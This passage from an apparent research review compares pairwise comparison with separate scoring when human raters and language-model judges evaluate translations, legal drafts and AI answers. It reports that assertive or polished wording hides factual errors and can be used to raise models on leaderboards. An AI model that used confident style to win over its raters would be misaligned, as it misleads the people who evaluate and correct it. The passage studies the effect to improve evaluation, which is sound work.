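Some of the increase in accuracy errors came from relabelling. Among the Chinese–English errors that translators marked in both formats, 724 moved into the accuracy category, mostly from terminology and style, and 133 moved out. The net gain of 591 is larger than the whole increase, which was 517 with minor and major errors combined.

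As a rough estimate from the same figures, translators working side by side marked 2,594 accuracy errors that they had not marked before and left out 2,668 that they had. This assumes that both sets of counts cover the same segments. By this estimate, seeing two translations changed which accuracy errors they found without increasing the number. Some of the errors counted as new may be earlier ones with slightly different highlighting.

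The newly marked errors may still have been more serious. Major accuracy errors rose by 907 while minor ones fell by 390, so translators either found worse errors or judged similar errors more harshly. Song and colleagues conclude that relabelling explains only part of the rise in major errors, but the size of that part can't be calculated from the published counts of relabelled errors, which don't include severity.

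Timing is another problem. The translators did the single marking in 2023, for a different purpose, and the side-by-side marking in 2024. By then they had another year of experience and had already judged the same texts. Any general change in how they worked would look like an effect of the format.

There is some sign of such a change in Chinese–English, where consistency also rose from 27% to 47% for translations that nobody had seen side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that practice with pairs sharpened the translators' standards, but an extra year of experience could have had the same effect. The further rise to 67% for translations they saw together is better evidence that the second translation itself helped.

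The experiment may understate the benefit of comparison. In single marking, the same three translators worked through all the translations of a document, one after another. A translator who had just read "coronavirus" in one version could have noticed the error "new crown" in the next.

Having the original text probably made comparison more useful too, because when two translations disagree, a translator can check which is right. A rater who sees two AI answers recommending different doses of a drug may have nothing to check them against. They would know that at least one answer is wrong but not which, and may choose the more confident one.

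The experiment also doesn't show whether people who only choose the better translation notice the same errors as people who mark them, because a preference doesn't record what they noticed. Plain preferences matched the ranking from side-by-side marks in 63% of segment pairs and the ranking from single marks in 55%, which suggests that translators reacted to some of the same things whenever they saw two translations together.

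### Two later tests

In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) compared raters' error marks with those of professional linguists. They used 600 English–Russian translations, two for each of 300 passages, and chose difficult passages on which the translations disagreed. Raters without formal translation training marked errors in the translations, viewing them either singly or side by side. The raters found 31.8% of the errors the linguists marked when they saw one translation and 39.3% when they saw two. For major errors, the figures were 49.8% and 55.7%.

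The extra marks were not just guesses, since the share that matched an error marked by a linguist was 46.4% in single marking and 47.1% side by side. Working side by side also took slightly less time. These results are stronger evidence for the exposure hypothesis than Song and colleagues' counts, because raters found more errors that experts recognised. But the linguists had also worked side by side, so if that view draws attention to particular kinds of error, their marks would favour raters who used it. Language models missed more errors when they saw two translations, so the benefit does not necessarily extend to model judges.

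In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators judge ten English–Japanese translations of the same documents, one to four at a time. When translators saw three at a time instead of one, the time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and their scores agreed more closely. But they also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, and every system's average score rose by between 1.6 and 6.5 points.

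Nobody checked these marks against an independent list of errors, so the missing ones could have been false alarms or real errors that hurried translators overlooked, and either would be compatible with the closer agreement. In a smaller trial, Zouhar and colleagues showed translations one at a time and changed only the instructions, the scoring scale and other parts of the interface. Marked errors rose from 2.8 to 3.5 per segment. Clearer guidance may help raters find errors whether or not they see a second translation.

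With contrastive ESA, raters can also record that every translation on the screen is bad, which they cannot do by ranking. They can give all of them scores from 0 to 20, which the guidelines define as "Not acceptable", meaning "unusable without complete retranslation". A stronger translation alongside lowered a translation's score by only about half a point on average, which would rarely move it into that range. The more serious risk is that a rater misses a fluent mistranslation and gives it a high score. Scores generally rose when translators saw several versions, so it is important to find out which errors they stopped marking.

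## Human raters judging AI answers

Unlike translators, people who judge AI answers often have no original text to check against, so they must know the subject, look up the facts or go by how the answer reads. Researchers have used both experienced attorneys and crowd workers paid per pair of answers as judges.

### Attorneys comparing and scoring legal drafts

The most direct test of the two formats on AI answers comes from law. Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from a benchmark owned by the legal AI company Harvey, such as analysing a court order or drafting a checklist for a share offering. For each task, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 drafts at each of three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions for the three levels differed only in one block, which set a single level for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of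 reasoning, willingness to take a position and handling of ambiguity.

Fifty-one attorneys, most with 3 to 35 years' experience on record, judged the drafts. For each task, they received one draft from each level. They alternated from task to task between scoring all three drafts against a rubric written by legal experts and comparing them in pairs. The comparisons were forced choices, with instructions to go with a slight preference "even if it feels like a coin toss". They gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons in total.

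| Measure | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling all judgments of a task | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual judgments that favoured the draft of higher intended quality (rubric ties count as half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the order matches perfectly, and 0 means it is unrelated. Much of the large gap in the first row comes from pooling votes. Each pair of levels on each task had about 17 comparisons. If each vote independently has a 66.9% chance of being right, a majority of 17 is right 93% of the time, so modest individual accuracy can produce an almost perfect order.

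Pooling also amplifies mistakes that most raters share. With 17 raters like those in the earlier example, a majority would choose the program with the hidden error 99% of the time.

The second row is a better guide to the value of a single judgment, and there comparisons lead by 12.7 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6). At the median pace, an attorney also took less time to compare three drafts with each other (about six minutes) than to score all three (about 14 minutes).

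### How much of the advantage was length

The better drafts were also longer. On a typical task, the excellent drafts were about twice as long as the intermediate ones. The draft of higher intended quality was longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons, so an attorney who always chose the longer draft would have scored almost perfectly. The attorneys clearly did not do this, but length may still have influenced their choices.

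Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the difference in length. They kept the excellent draft and had the model rewrite the other at the same intended quality, but longer. For example, if the excellent draft had 1,400 words and the other had 1,000, the rewrite would have about 1,800. Twelve of the original attorneys then judged 300 of these altered pairs. The excellent draft had won 70.3% of the original comparisons, but only 43.7% of the new ones.

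To estimate the share due to length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps a draft as much as being shorter hurts it. Writing *L* for the part of the advantage associated with length and *Q* for the rest:

win rate before = 50% + *Q* + *L* = 70.3%

win rate after = 50% + *Q* − *L* = 43.7%

Solving these gives *L* = 13.3 points and *Q* = 7.0 points, so about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 94%. With equal lengths, the excellent draft would win 57% of comparisons. This is not far above the rubrics' 54%, although the two figures come from different sets of judgments.

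Some of this preference for length may be reasonable, because a longer legal memo can cover more exceptions and counterarguments. The rewriting may also have changed the drafts in other ways. In the original pairs, a larger gap in length did not make attorneys more likely to choose the better draft, so they were not simply rewarding extra words. The follow-up used only comparisons, so it doesn't show whether the rubric scores also depended on length.

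### Why the rubrics did worse

The rubrics had between 2 and 26 criteria, most of which could not distinguish the drafts. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent and intermediate drafts on the same criterion, both drafts received the same number of points 75.4% of the time. The excellent draft received more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5%. The figures for adjacent levels were similar.

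One task was to identify the form a company must file when shareholders contest a proposal, and its rubric had two criteria. If a rubric gives a point for naming the right form, a careful analysis and a shallow one can both earn it. The researchers examined five rubrics in detail and found that 80% of the items related to the six qualities, but mostly to completeness. An attorney comparing two drafts could also give credit for a sharper argument or a sounder recommendation.

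The experiment therefore tests only these particular rubrics. Other rubrics might separate the drafts better, and Yang and colleagues released the data so that others can try them.

### No planted errors

The comparisons were better and cheaper for ranking the drafts, but the experiment provides very little evidence on whether they also helped attorneys catch defects. Yang and colleagues varied depth, precision and similar qualities, and did not insert any mistakes. A misquoted clause or an invented case could appear at any of the three levels, and nobody counted how many the attorneys noticed.

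The excellent drafts may even have contained more mistakes, because they said more. When the language model GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics' penalties for faults, it deducted an average of 1.9 points from intermediate drafts, 2.3 from good ones and 3.0 from excellent ones. If those deductions were correct, the drafts that attorneys preferred had more faults, but a model judge may also wrongly flag more faults in a longer text. When the researchers removed the attorneys' own deductions, the rankings barely changed.

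The attorneys' speed is another reason for caution. The reference documents sometimes ran to more than 100 pages, and the instructions allowed attorneys to skim or search them. In under two minutes, an experienced lawyer can form a sound impression of which memo is more thorough, but can't check every citation in both.

Attorneys with at least 20 years' experience chose the draft intended to be better in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.6% for those with three years or less. The groups were small, with only three attorneys in the least experienced one. The senior attorneys may have cared less about length, noticed faults that the others missed, or had different tastes. An experiment using drafts with known errors could distinguish these explanations.

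The comparisons also couldn't show whether any draft was fit to send to a client. The lowest level was "intermediate", and attorneys had no way to reject both drafts.

### Confident answers with factual errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined which errors raters notice. The language models in the study are long out of date, but the results concern how people read. The answers summarised news articles, described products or explained how to do something. One group of crowd workers marked each answer yes or no for ten kinds of error. A separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Both groups saw two answers at a time but judged each individually.

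The researchers then estimated how much the overall score fell when an answer contained each kind of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's own material lowered it much less. Refusals are easier to spot than factual errors, which take effort to check. Workers also agreed with each other more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64).

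The workers who gave overall scores may have produced this result because they missed the factual errors, or because they noticed them and decided that they mattered little. The estimate is also based on errors that other crowd workers marked, so it doesn't account for any that those workers missed.

A second experiment shows how many errors the raters missed. Hosking and colleagues gave the models a hidden instruction to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

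| Style of answer | Crowd workers marked a factual error | The researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the three styles in exactly the wrong order for factual errors, finding the fewest in the assertive answers, which contained the most. They marked a factual error in about six of every ten cautious answers in which the researchers had found one, but in about one of every ten such assertive answers.

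The researchers checked at most about 60 answers in each style, so the percentages in the last column are rough. They also knew what they were looking for, and describe their marks as "not strictly an unbiased set". Even so, the gap for assertive answers is far too large to come from a few disputed cases.

Confident wording was a distractor feature here even though the workers weren't choosing between answers. They were doing a form of absolute grading close to error marking. They were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but judging by their pay, they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair while looking for at least seven kinds of error in each answer. Separate scores therefore don't protect against hidden errors if raters lack the time or knowledge to find them.

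The results also don't support the hypothesis that a second answer exposes errors, because these workers always had one in view and still missed most of the mistakes. But none of them saw answers one at a time, so they might have missed even more without a second answer. The two answers also came from different models and may have covered few of the same points, which would have left workers little to cross-check.

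Assertive answers tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could run either way, since workers might also perceive a good answer as more assertive. The cautious answers received the lowest scores, although the researchers found the fewest factual errors in them.

Asking about errors first may make an overall score reflect them better. The workers who marked errors also gave overall scores, and these matched almost every kind of error more closely than the scores of workers who had not seen the list of errors. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the list drew attention to the errors. But a halo effect could explain part of the closer match, if workers who disliked an answer both scored it low and marked more errors in it. The study's attention checks, which showed workers an answer to a different question, provide evidence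 of this. Workers marked these answers as factually wrong more often, even though the mismatch did not make their statements false.

### The same answers rated and compared

Confident wording might do even more harm when raters compare answers, or it might do less. Finding out requires judgments of the same answers in both formats, which Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected for *Peering Through Preferences*. Alpaca-7B, an early language model, wrote 1,000 short answers. Thirteen crowd workers rated them one at a time from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared them in 500 pairs. For each format, the researchers combined three workers' verdicts and counted the higher-rated answer as the winner.

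| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons gave the same verdict | 40.6% |
| Ratings tied, but comparisons produced a winner | 27.5% |
| Ratings produced a winner, but comparisons tied | 17.5% |
| Ratings and comparisons produced opposite winners | 14.2% |

Pairwise comparison and absolute grading gave different verdicts on 59.4% of pairs, usually because one produced a tie and the other did not. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same numbers of wins and ties would have matched on about 33% of pairs. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same answer about two-thirds of the time.

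These figures probably overstate the effect of format, because different people did the rating and the comparing, and two groups using the same format would also disagree. When the researchers compared a fourth worker's choices with the majority of the other three, agreement was only 62.7%, even with half credit when just one side declared a tie. Measuring the effect of format would require a second group to repeat each task, so that disagreement between formats could be compared with disagreement within each one.

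The two formats disagreed more often when the answers were close in quality. The two answers' ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points when both formats produced the same winner, and 1.28 when they produced opposite winners. The choice of format hardly matters when an error is easy to see. In one published example, which pairs a correct answer to a simple factual question with an incorrect one, workers in both formats recognised the mistake and the ratings were far apart.

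Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which annotators saw both answers and rated each from 1 to 7. On 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings implied a different order than single ratings did. Showing a second answer alone therefore produced about as much disagreement as switching from ratings to comparisons. This fits the evidence from dictionaries and translations that what raters see affects their judgments separately from what they have to decide. Here too, however, some of the disagreement would have appeared if annotators had just repeated the single ratings.

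Length had no visible effect on the comparisons. The preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, whereas the attorneys preferred longer drafts. The model could write no more than a short paragraph or two, which left little room for length to sway the raters. Comparing answers therefore does not always lead raters to prefer the longer one.

### A pair in which both answers failed

In their summary, Bansal and colleagues say that people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when they compared two answers. The first example in their appendix, a pair in which both answers failed, shows the reverse.

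The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with one blank and between 15 and 30 words. The question had to mention PersonX and PersonY once each, with PersonX as the correct answer. The first response was a question about which of two people was better at peeling oranges. It had no blank and revealed the answer. The second was a rambling story about two people sharing an orange. It had the same two flaws, was far too long, and repeated both names.

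Two of the three workers who compared the responses chose the second. One thought it worked as a riddle and found the first "kind of boring in comparison". The third noticed that neither response contained a blank, and preferred the first because the second included its own answer.

The workers who rated a single response went through the requirements. Three of them scored the first response 4, 4 and 5 out of 7, and three others scored the second response 2, 1 and 2. The worker who gave the 1, the lowest possible score, listed the repeated names and the word count among the reasons.

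This is what the hypothesis about comparisons predicts. Both responses were missing the blank, so it didn't help raters choose between them, and they chose the livelier story. Raters who saw only one response could compare it only with the instructions. But this is one example with nine raters, and the researchers selected it because the two formats gave different results. Raters could also easily verify the failures by rereading the task, so the example shows how they weigh visible faults, not whether they can find hidden ones.

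### What the options let raters record

In that study, workers who noticed that both responses lacked a blank had no button to record this. The third button read "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", and the words in brackets discouraged workers from choosing it. Workers still declared a tie in about 31% of pairs, but their votes don't show how many of those ties were between two bad responses.

In *REPA*, Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues (2025) separated the two meanings and asked more specific questions. They collected 1,003 requests in Russian, each with answers from two language models. Three annotators compared each pair on ten kinds of error and then overall. For factual accuracy, for example, they decided which answer was more truthful. Each time they could choose the first answer, the second, "both are good" or "both are bad".

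Each pair of answers receives 11 verdicts. If both answers get a date wrong but only one breaks off mid-sentence, annotators can choose "both are bad" for factual accuracy and prefer the complete answer on interruptions. Developers can then see that the preferred answer also contains a factual error.

The separate verdicts also produced different Bradley–Terry rankings. A small version of Llama 2 came first overall and for factual accuracy, while other models came first for fluency and for avoiding self-contradiction. An overall preference alone would not have shown these differences.

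At least two of the three annotators chose the same label in 89.3% of cases for factual accuracy and 89.0% for the overall verdict. Three people picking at random from the four labels would do so 62.5% of the time. For refusals and self-contradictions, at least two annotators always agreed, perhaps because most answers contained neither and annotators could mark both answers as good.

Asking annotators about truthfulness should lead them to consider facts they might otherwise overlook, though they can still miss a hidden mistake and choose "both are good". Pugachev and colleagues did not test whether the question has this effect, because they had no group that gave only an overall preference and no list of known errors.

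The table shows what each study would record about two answers that both fail, assuming that the raters notice.

| Study | Options | Record when both answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, comparisons | First or second | A winner |
| Bansal and colleagues, comparisons | First, second, or equally good or bad | A winner, or a tie that could also mean both are good |
| Bansal and colleagues, ratings | 1 to 7 for each answer | Two low scores |
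| Hosking and colleagues, error marks | Yes or no for each kind of error in each answer | The kinds of error in each answer |
| Pugachev and colleagues | First, second, both good or both bad, for each kind of error and overall | "Both are bad" for each shared kind of error and overall |

### Combining a rubric with a comparison

Raters can also check both answers against a rubric before choosing between them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this method on 1,147 difficult pairs from existing collections of human preferences. To select the pairs, the researchers looked for complicated instructions, faulty reasoning, and worse answers that had a superficial advantage, such as being at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone.

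Experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes/no questions for each pair. They saw only the user's request, so they could not tailor the questions to either answer. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists and removed anything subjective or inessential.

The researchers gave the pairs to seven language models and measured how often each chose the answer that people preferred. The models did so 39% to 57% of the time with no rubric, 47% to 60% when they first wrote their own rubrics, and 73% to 85% with the human rubrics. The figures without a rubric are low partly because the pairs were selected to mislead, but the gain from human rubrics was large for every model.

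The outcome depended mostly on what the rubric covered. In one pair, the user wanted a program to convert every possible query from one database language to another, which is not feasible. The human rubric required the answer to admit this and to state which queries it could handle. A model's rubric instead required particular software libraries that the user had never mentioned. The honest answer won under the human rubric, but a partial converter that claimed to handle everything won under the model's.

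A question about feasibility makes the judge look for a hidden fault, as "uses every number in the list" would for the faulty Python program. Even a short list of questions can help. One model reached 75% accuracy with only two of the human questions per pair and 85% with eight.

Judges can still pick a winner when a rubric shows that both answers fail an essential requirement. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for a screenplay about a real National Football League quarterback. One answer invented a player, and the other used a real player in a college setting and was not in screenplay format. The model judge noted that both failed the requirement for a real professional player, then counted how many other requirements each had met and named a winner. Their accuracy test counts only the choice between the answers, so it gives a judge no credit for recognising that neither is acceptable.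 Developers can still identify such cases if they keep the marks for each criterion and specify which criteria an answer must meet.

Yang and colleagues suggest a similar combination for experts, with the rubric guiding the comparison instead of producing a score. An attorney would check both drafts for the points that a competent memo must contain, then decide which was better overall. This might preserve the attorneys' sense of which argument is stronger while making them rely less on length, but it would take longer than two minutes. Yang and colleagues also mention work that derives rubrics from comparisons raters have already made. Such a rubric can explain what raters preferred, but it would miss the kinds of errors they overlooked, since they could not have based their preferences on them.

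None of these five studies planted a visible error in one answer and a hidden error in the other and then varied the format. Such an experiment could use answers with known errors, like the two Python programs. Some raters would see one answer and others would see both, and within each group some would score the answers while others marked errors. A third group would see both answers and choose the better one. Afterwards, all raters would list any errors they had noticed. Comparing raters who did the same task but saw different numbers of answers would show whether seeing a second answer helps them find errors. Comparing raters who saw both answers but did different tasks would show whether having to choose makes them stop looking too soon. Researchers could also use Hosking and colleagues' hidden instructions to generate assertive and cautious versions of each answer, and measure whether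 confident wording hides errors more effectively in one format than in another.

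## Language models judging flawed answers

Experiments on model judges come closer than the human studies to separating the effects of format, flaw and wording, because a researcher can plant a flaw in one answer, give the judge the same two answers in both formats, and repeat the judgment fifty times. Many of these experiments used models that are now several generations old. Their exact figures are out of date, but tests from 2026 show some of the same patterns.

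### When both answers are wrong

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave language models two worked solutions to a mathematical problem and asked whether the first, the second, both or neither was correct. Eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families wrote the solutions and also served as judges. The problems came from GSM8K (school word problems), AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice questions) and the hardest levels of MATH (competition problems).

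The four best judges were right more than 95% of the time when both solutions were correct. When exactly one was correct, the best results were close to 80%. The judges did worst when both were wrong, although they had a verdict for exactly that case. They seldom used it:

| Judge | Both correct | Only one correct | Both incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.8% | 39.8% | 8.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 54.9% | 39.4% | 5.6% |
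| Qwen 2.5 14B | 50.2% | 43.0% | 6.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.6% | 31.3% | 16.0% |

Three of the four judges rejected both solutions in fewer than 9% of pairs, which seems too few given the models' accuracies. If the eight models made their mistakes independently, both solutions would be wrong in about 16% to 19% of pairs, depending on the weight given to each set of problems. The true share is probably higher, since several models tend to fail on the same hard problems.

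A judge that cannot solve a problem has little to check the solutions against. Llama 3.1 70B judged 90% of pairs correctly on GSM8K, where it solved 93% of the problems itself, but only 61% on MATH, where it solved 47%. Today's leading models find such problems easy and would presumably judge these pairs much better, but the weakness should reappear on questions that are too hard for them.

The judges also tended to favour the stronger model when it was wrong. On school problems that Gemma 2 2B, the weakest model, had solved and Qwen 2.5 14B had not, Llama 3.1 70B gave the correct verdict in 15% of 20 judgments. On MATH problems where the reverse was true, it was right 95% of the time. Stephan and colleagues suspect that capable models write more convincingly. A simple classifier that saw only word choice or grammatical patterns predicted 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts, compared with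 50% to 55% for always guessing "both correct".

Favouring the stronger model does little harm to a ranking. The large judges identified the more accurate model in every pair of models, but they often missed that both had got a particular problem wrong. The experiment shows that a "both bad" option is of little use to a judge that has not found the errors. It doesn't show that comparing solutions caused the judges to miss them, because no judge graded solutions one at a time.

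### Choosing the less wrong answer

A judge may have to say which of two answers is better even when it knows that both are wrong. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested this on four tasks in which they could measure how far a wrong answer was from the truth.

| Task | What makes a wrong answer less wrong |
|---|---|
| Fill three blanks with names that fit a set of facts | More blanks filled correctly |
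| Find the shortest path through a network | A path length closer to the shortest |
| Write a person's biography | A larger share of statements that Wikipedia passages support |
| Answer a multiple-choice question about common sense | A higher plausibility score from a separate model |

For the network task, the measure is:

closeness = 1 − (length of the answer's path − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

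If the shortest path has length 5 and the longest has length 17, an answer of 8 scores 0.75 and an answer of 11 scores 0.5. These scores measure distance from the truth, not harm, so a biography with one libellous falsehood would count as less wrong than one with three wrong dates.

Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each answered every question ten times. The researchers discarded the correct answers and paired up the rest. The same three models then judged these wrong answers, either by picking the less wrong answer in a pair or by scoring answers from 0 to 5. GPT-4o was the best judge. Random guessing would pick the less wrong answer in a pair half the time.

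| GPT-4o's method | Pairs included | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | All | 0.562 |
| Comparison | Those with the same verdict in both orders | 0.624 |
| Scoring | The half with the widest gaps between scores | 0.641 |
| Scoring | The tenth with the widest gaps between scores | 0.709 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that scoring is the best method, but the rows do not cover the same pairs. The last row includes only pairs with a wide gap between their scores. Such a gap usually means that one answer is much worse than the other, so this row leaves out most of the hard cases. Across the three judges, scoring was 65% more accurate with this filter than without it, which implies an accuracy of about 0.37 on all pairs. That is below chance because the judges often gave both answers the same score, and a tie could not match the true order. Without a filter, the same judges' comparisons had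 an average accuracy of about 0.52.

The better method therefore depends on whether the user can discard pairs. A developer collecting training data can discard them because wrong answers are easy to produce, but a user who needs a verdict on two particular answers cannot. The scoring prompt could contain several answers to the same question, so this was not pure absolute grading, and some of its accuracy may have come from the model seeing the answers together.

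GPT-4o was much worse at judging its own mistakes than Llama's. With the strictest filter, its scores correctly ordered pairs of Llama's wrong answers to the fill-in-the-blank task 79% of the time, but pairs of its own wrong answers only 40% of the time. The error that led a model to write a wrong answer may well recur when it judges that answer. Always choosing the longer answer in these pairs was right slightly less than half the time.

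### Training on pairs of wrong answers

Yao and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on 4,000 pairs of wrong answers. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model directly, without a reward model, to make the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The table shows the changes averaged over the four tasks, for training pairs drawn from all three models' answers.

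| Source of the preferences | Change in correct answers (points) | Change in closeness of the remaining wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's comparisons, same verdict in both orders | +3.7 | +7.4 |
| GPT-4o's scores, widest half of gaps | +3.8 | +6.1 |
| GPT-4o's scores, widest tenth of gaps | +7.0 | +8.4 |
| The measures of closeness themselves | +4.9 | +8.2 |

The model never saw a correct answer in this training but still gave more correct answers afterwards. Most of the improvement came from the shortest-path and biography tasks. With training on the tenth of answer pairs with the widest score gaps, the share of correct shortest paths rose from 14% to 30%, and the share of correct biographies rose from 3% to 13%. Results on the two multiple-choice tasks hardly changed.

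These results support scoring only weakly. Preferences taken from the true measures should have worked best, but they produced fewer additional correct answers than GPT-4o's imperfect scores did. Each task had only about 40 to 60 test questions, so differences of two or three points between rows could easily be chance. Comparisons also did better at narrowing the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When Llama trained on its own wrong answers, preferences from comparisons narrowed that gap by 9.4 points, while preferences from the tenth of answer pairs whose scores differed most narrowed it by about 1 point.

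On the three tasks where the researchers tried pairs that included a correct answer, these pairs raised the share of correct answers by 13.4 points, compared with 6.0 points for the best-scored pairs of wrong answers. A preference between two wrong answers can therefore help when no correct answer is available.

### Confident wording and other distractors

Crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, who judged each answer individually, were less likely to notice errors in confidently worded answers. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether the effect of such wording on model judges depends on whether they compare answers or grade them separately. They first had four open models judge pairs of answers and recorded which answer each model favoured. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to keep every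 fact and figure, including the wrong ones. The judges then evaluated the pair again.

The rewritten answer overtook its rival in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately. All three styles had nearly the same effect, and judges with 70 billion parameters or more did no better than judges with 3 billion. The experiment measures how easily style changes a verdict, but not how often the verdict is wrong, because nobody had established which answer in each pair was better.

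In a further experiment, Tripathi and colleagues took 400 requests, each with three formatting rules that a program can check, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs". For each request, GPT-4 wrote one response that obeyed all the rules and others that broke one, two or three of them. The researchers then made only the flawed responses more assertive.

Before this change, judges using either format usually ranked the response that followed the rules first, especially when the other broke several. Afterwards, the comparisons became much less accurate, most of all when the flawed response broke only one or two rules, while the scores stayed about as accurate. The judges' instructions mentioned only the formatting rules, so tone should have made no difference in either format.

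This is some of the clearest evidence that comparisons favor polished but flawed answers. But the flaws were violations of explicit rules given to the judge, and one response in each pair had no such flaw. The experiment doesn't show that a judge scoring the faulty Python program alone would find the dropped number.

Developers could exploit the effect to raise their models' positions on a leaderboard. When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons and moved less in one based on scores.

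### Noticing a flaw and choosing the answer anyway

In *The Comparative Trap* (2025), Jeong, Park and colleagues found that the better format depends on the kind of pair. They used 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary pairs, along with 319 deceptive pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but departs from it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each judge agreed with people. The "combined" columns are for a method the researchers call PREPAIR.

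| Judge | Deceptive: scoring | Deceptive: comparison | Deceptive: combined | Ordinary: scoring | Ordinary: comparison | Ordinary: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Scoring did better than comparison on every row of deceptive pairs but worse on every row of ordinary pairs. On deceptive pairs, the advantage of scoring shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, so stronger judges may be less easily misled when they compare such answers.

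The researchers then asked a judge to explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, and read 100 explanations that had ended in the wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it went on to choose, so most of the mistakes came from giving a flaw too little weight rather than missing it. In one case, the user asked for a single example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer described a robot vacuum cleaner, and the other listed applications in medicine, finance and elsewhere. The judge chose the list because it was broader.

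PREPAIR has the judge assess each answer separately, then choose between them using both assessments. For the same request, the judge criticized the list in its separate assessment for going beyond what the user wanted, and then chose the vacuum cleaner answer.

Jeong and colleagues also tested a variation that helps to explain why the method works, in which the judge could see both answers while writing the two assessments. On deceptive pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo then scored only 37.6%, compared with 54.2% when it assessed the answers separately. GPT-4o mini scored 68.7% with both answers visible and 78.1% separately, while GPT-4o did equally well both ways. Seeing the other answer affected the weaker judges' assessments, so writing down strengths and weaknesses was not enough for them. This fits Popov and colleagues' finding that language models missed more translation errors when they saw two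 versions.

PREPAIR requires an extra model call for each answer, but a developer who compares one answer with many others can reuse that answer's assessment. It loses a little accuracy on ordinary pairs with two of the four judges. Like any comparison, it picks a winner even if the judge finds a serious error in both answers when assessing them separately.

### Stability or insensitivity

Scores may be stable partly because judges give different answers the same mark. A judge that gave every answer a 6 out of 7 would never change its verdict because of tone, but it would be useless. In Tripathi and colleagues' set of responses that all obeyed the formatting rules, separate scores produced ties in 85% to 93% of pairs, while comparisons produced ties in 2% to 7%. A tie was the right verdict there, but we can't tell from these figures whether the judges recognised equal quality or simply gave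 most responses the same mark. The experiment with broken rules shows that scores did respond to clear violations, but not how well they reflect smaller differences.

Ties may also partly explain why scores did poorly on ordinary pairs. For those pairs, Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores, which often tie. On another set of 358 pairs, they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, which makes ties rare. Comparison still did better, but by 93.9% to 90.2% for GPT-4o instead of 69.4% to 52.3%. The two sets also differ in other ways, so ties may not account for the whole change.

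The strongest case for comparison comes from Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. In best-of-*n* selection, a system writes several answers to a question and a judge picks the one to show the user. Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement the judge captured:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random choices)

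Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the system has to pick one at random, and its pick has an average quality of 0.74, which is a recovery of 0%.

GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 67% of pairs tied. Its recovery was 21.0%. Landesberg then had it judge 7,000 pairs in both formats.

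| GPT-5's method | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Comparison, with ties allowed | 3.9% | 61.2% |

GPT-5 often identified the better answer in a pairwise comparison even when it gave both answers the same score. Among 3,662 tied pairs in which one answer had higher reference quality, GPT-5 chose that answer 78.5% of the time.

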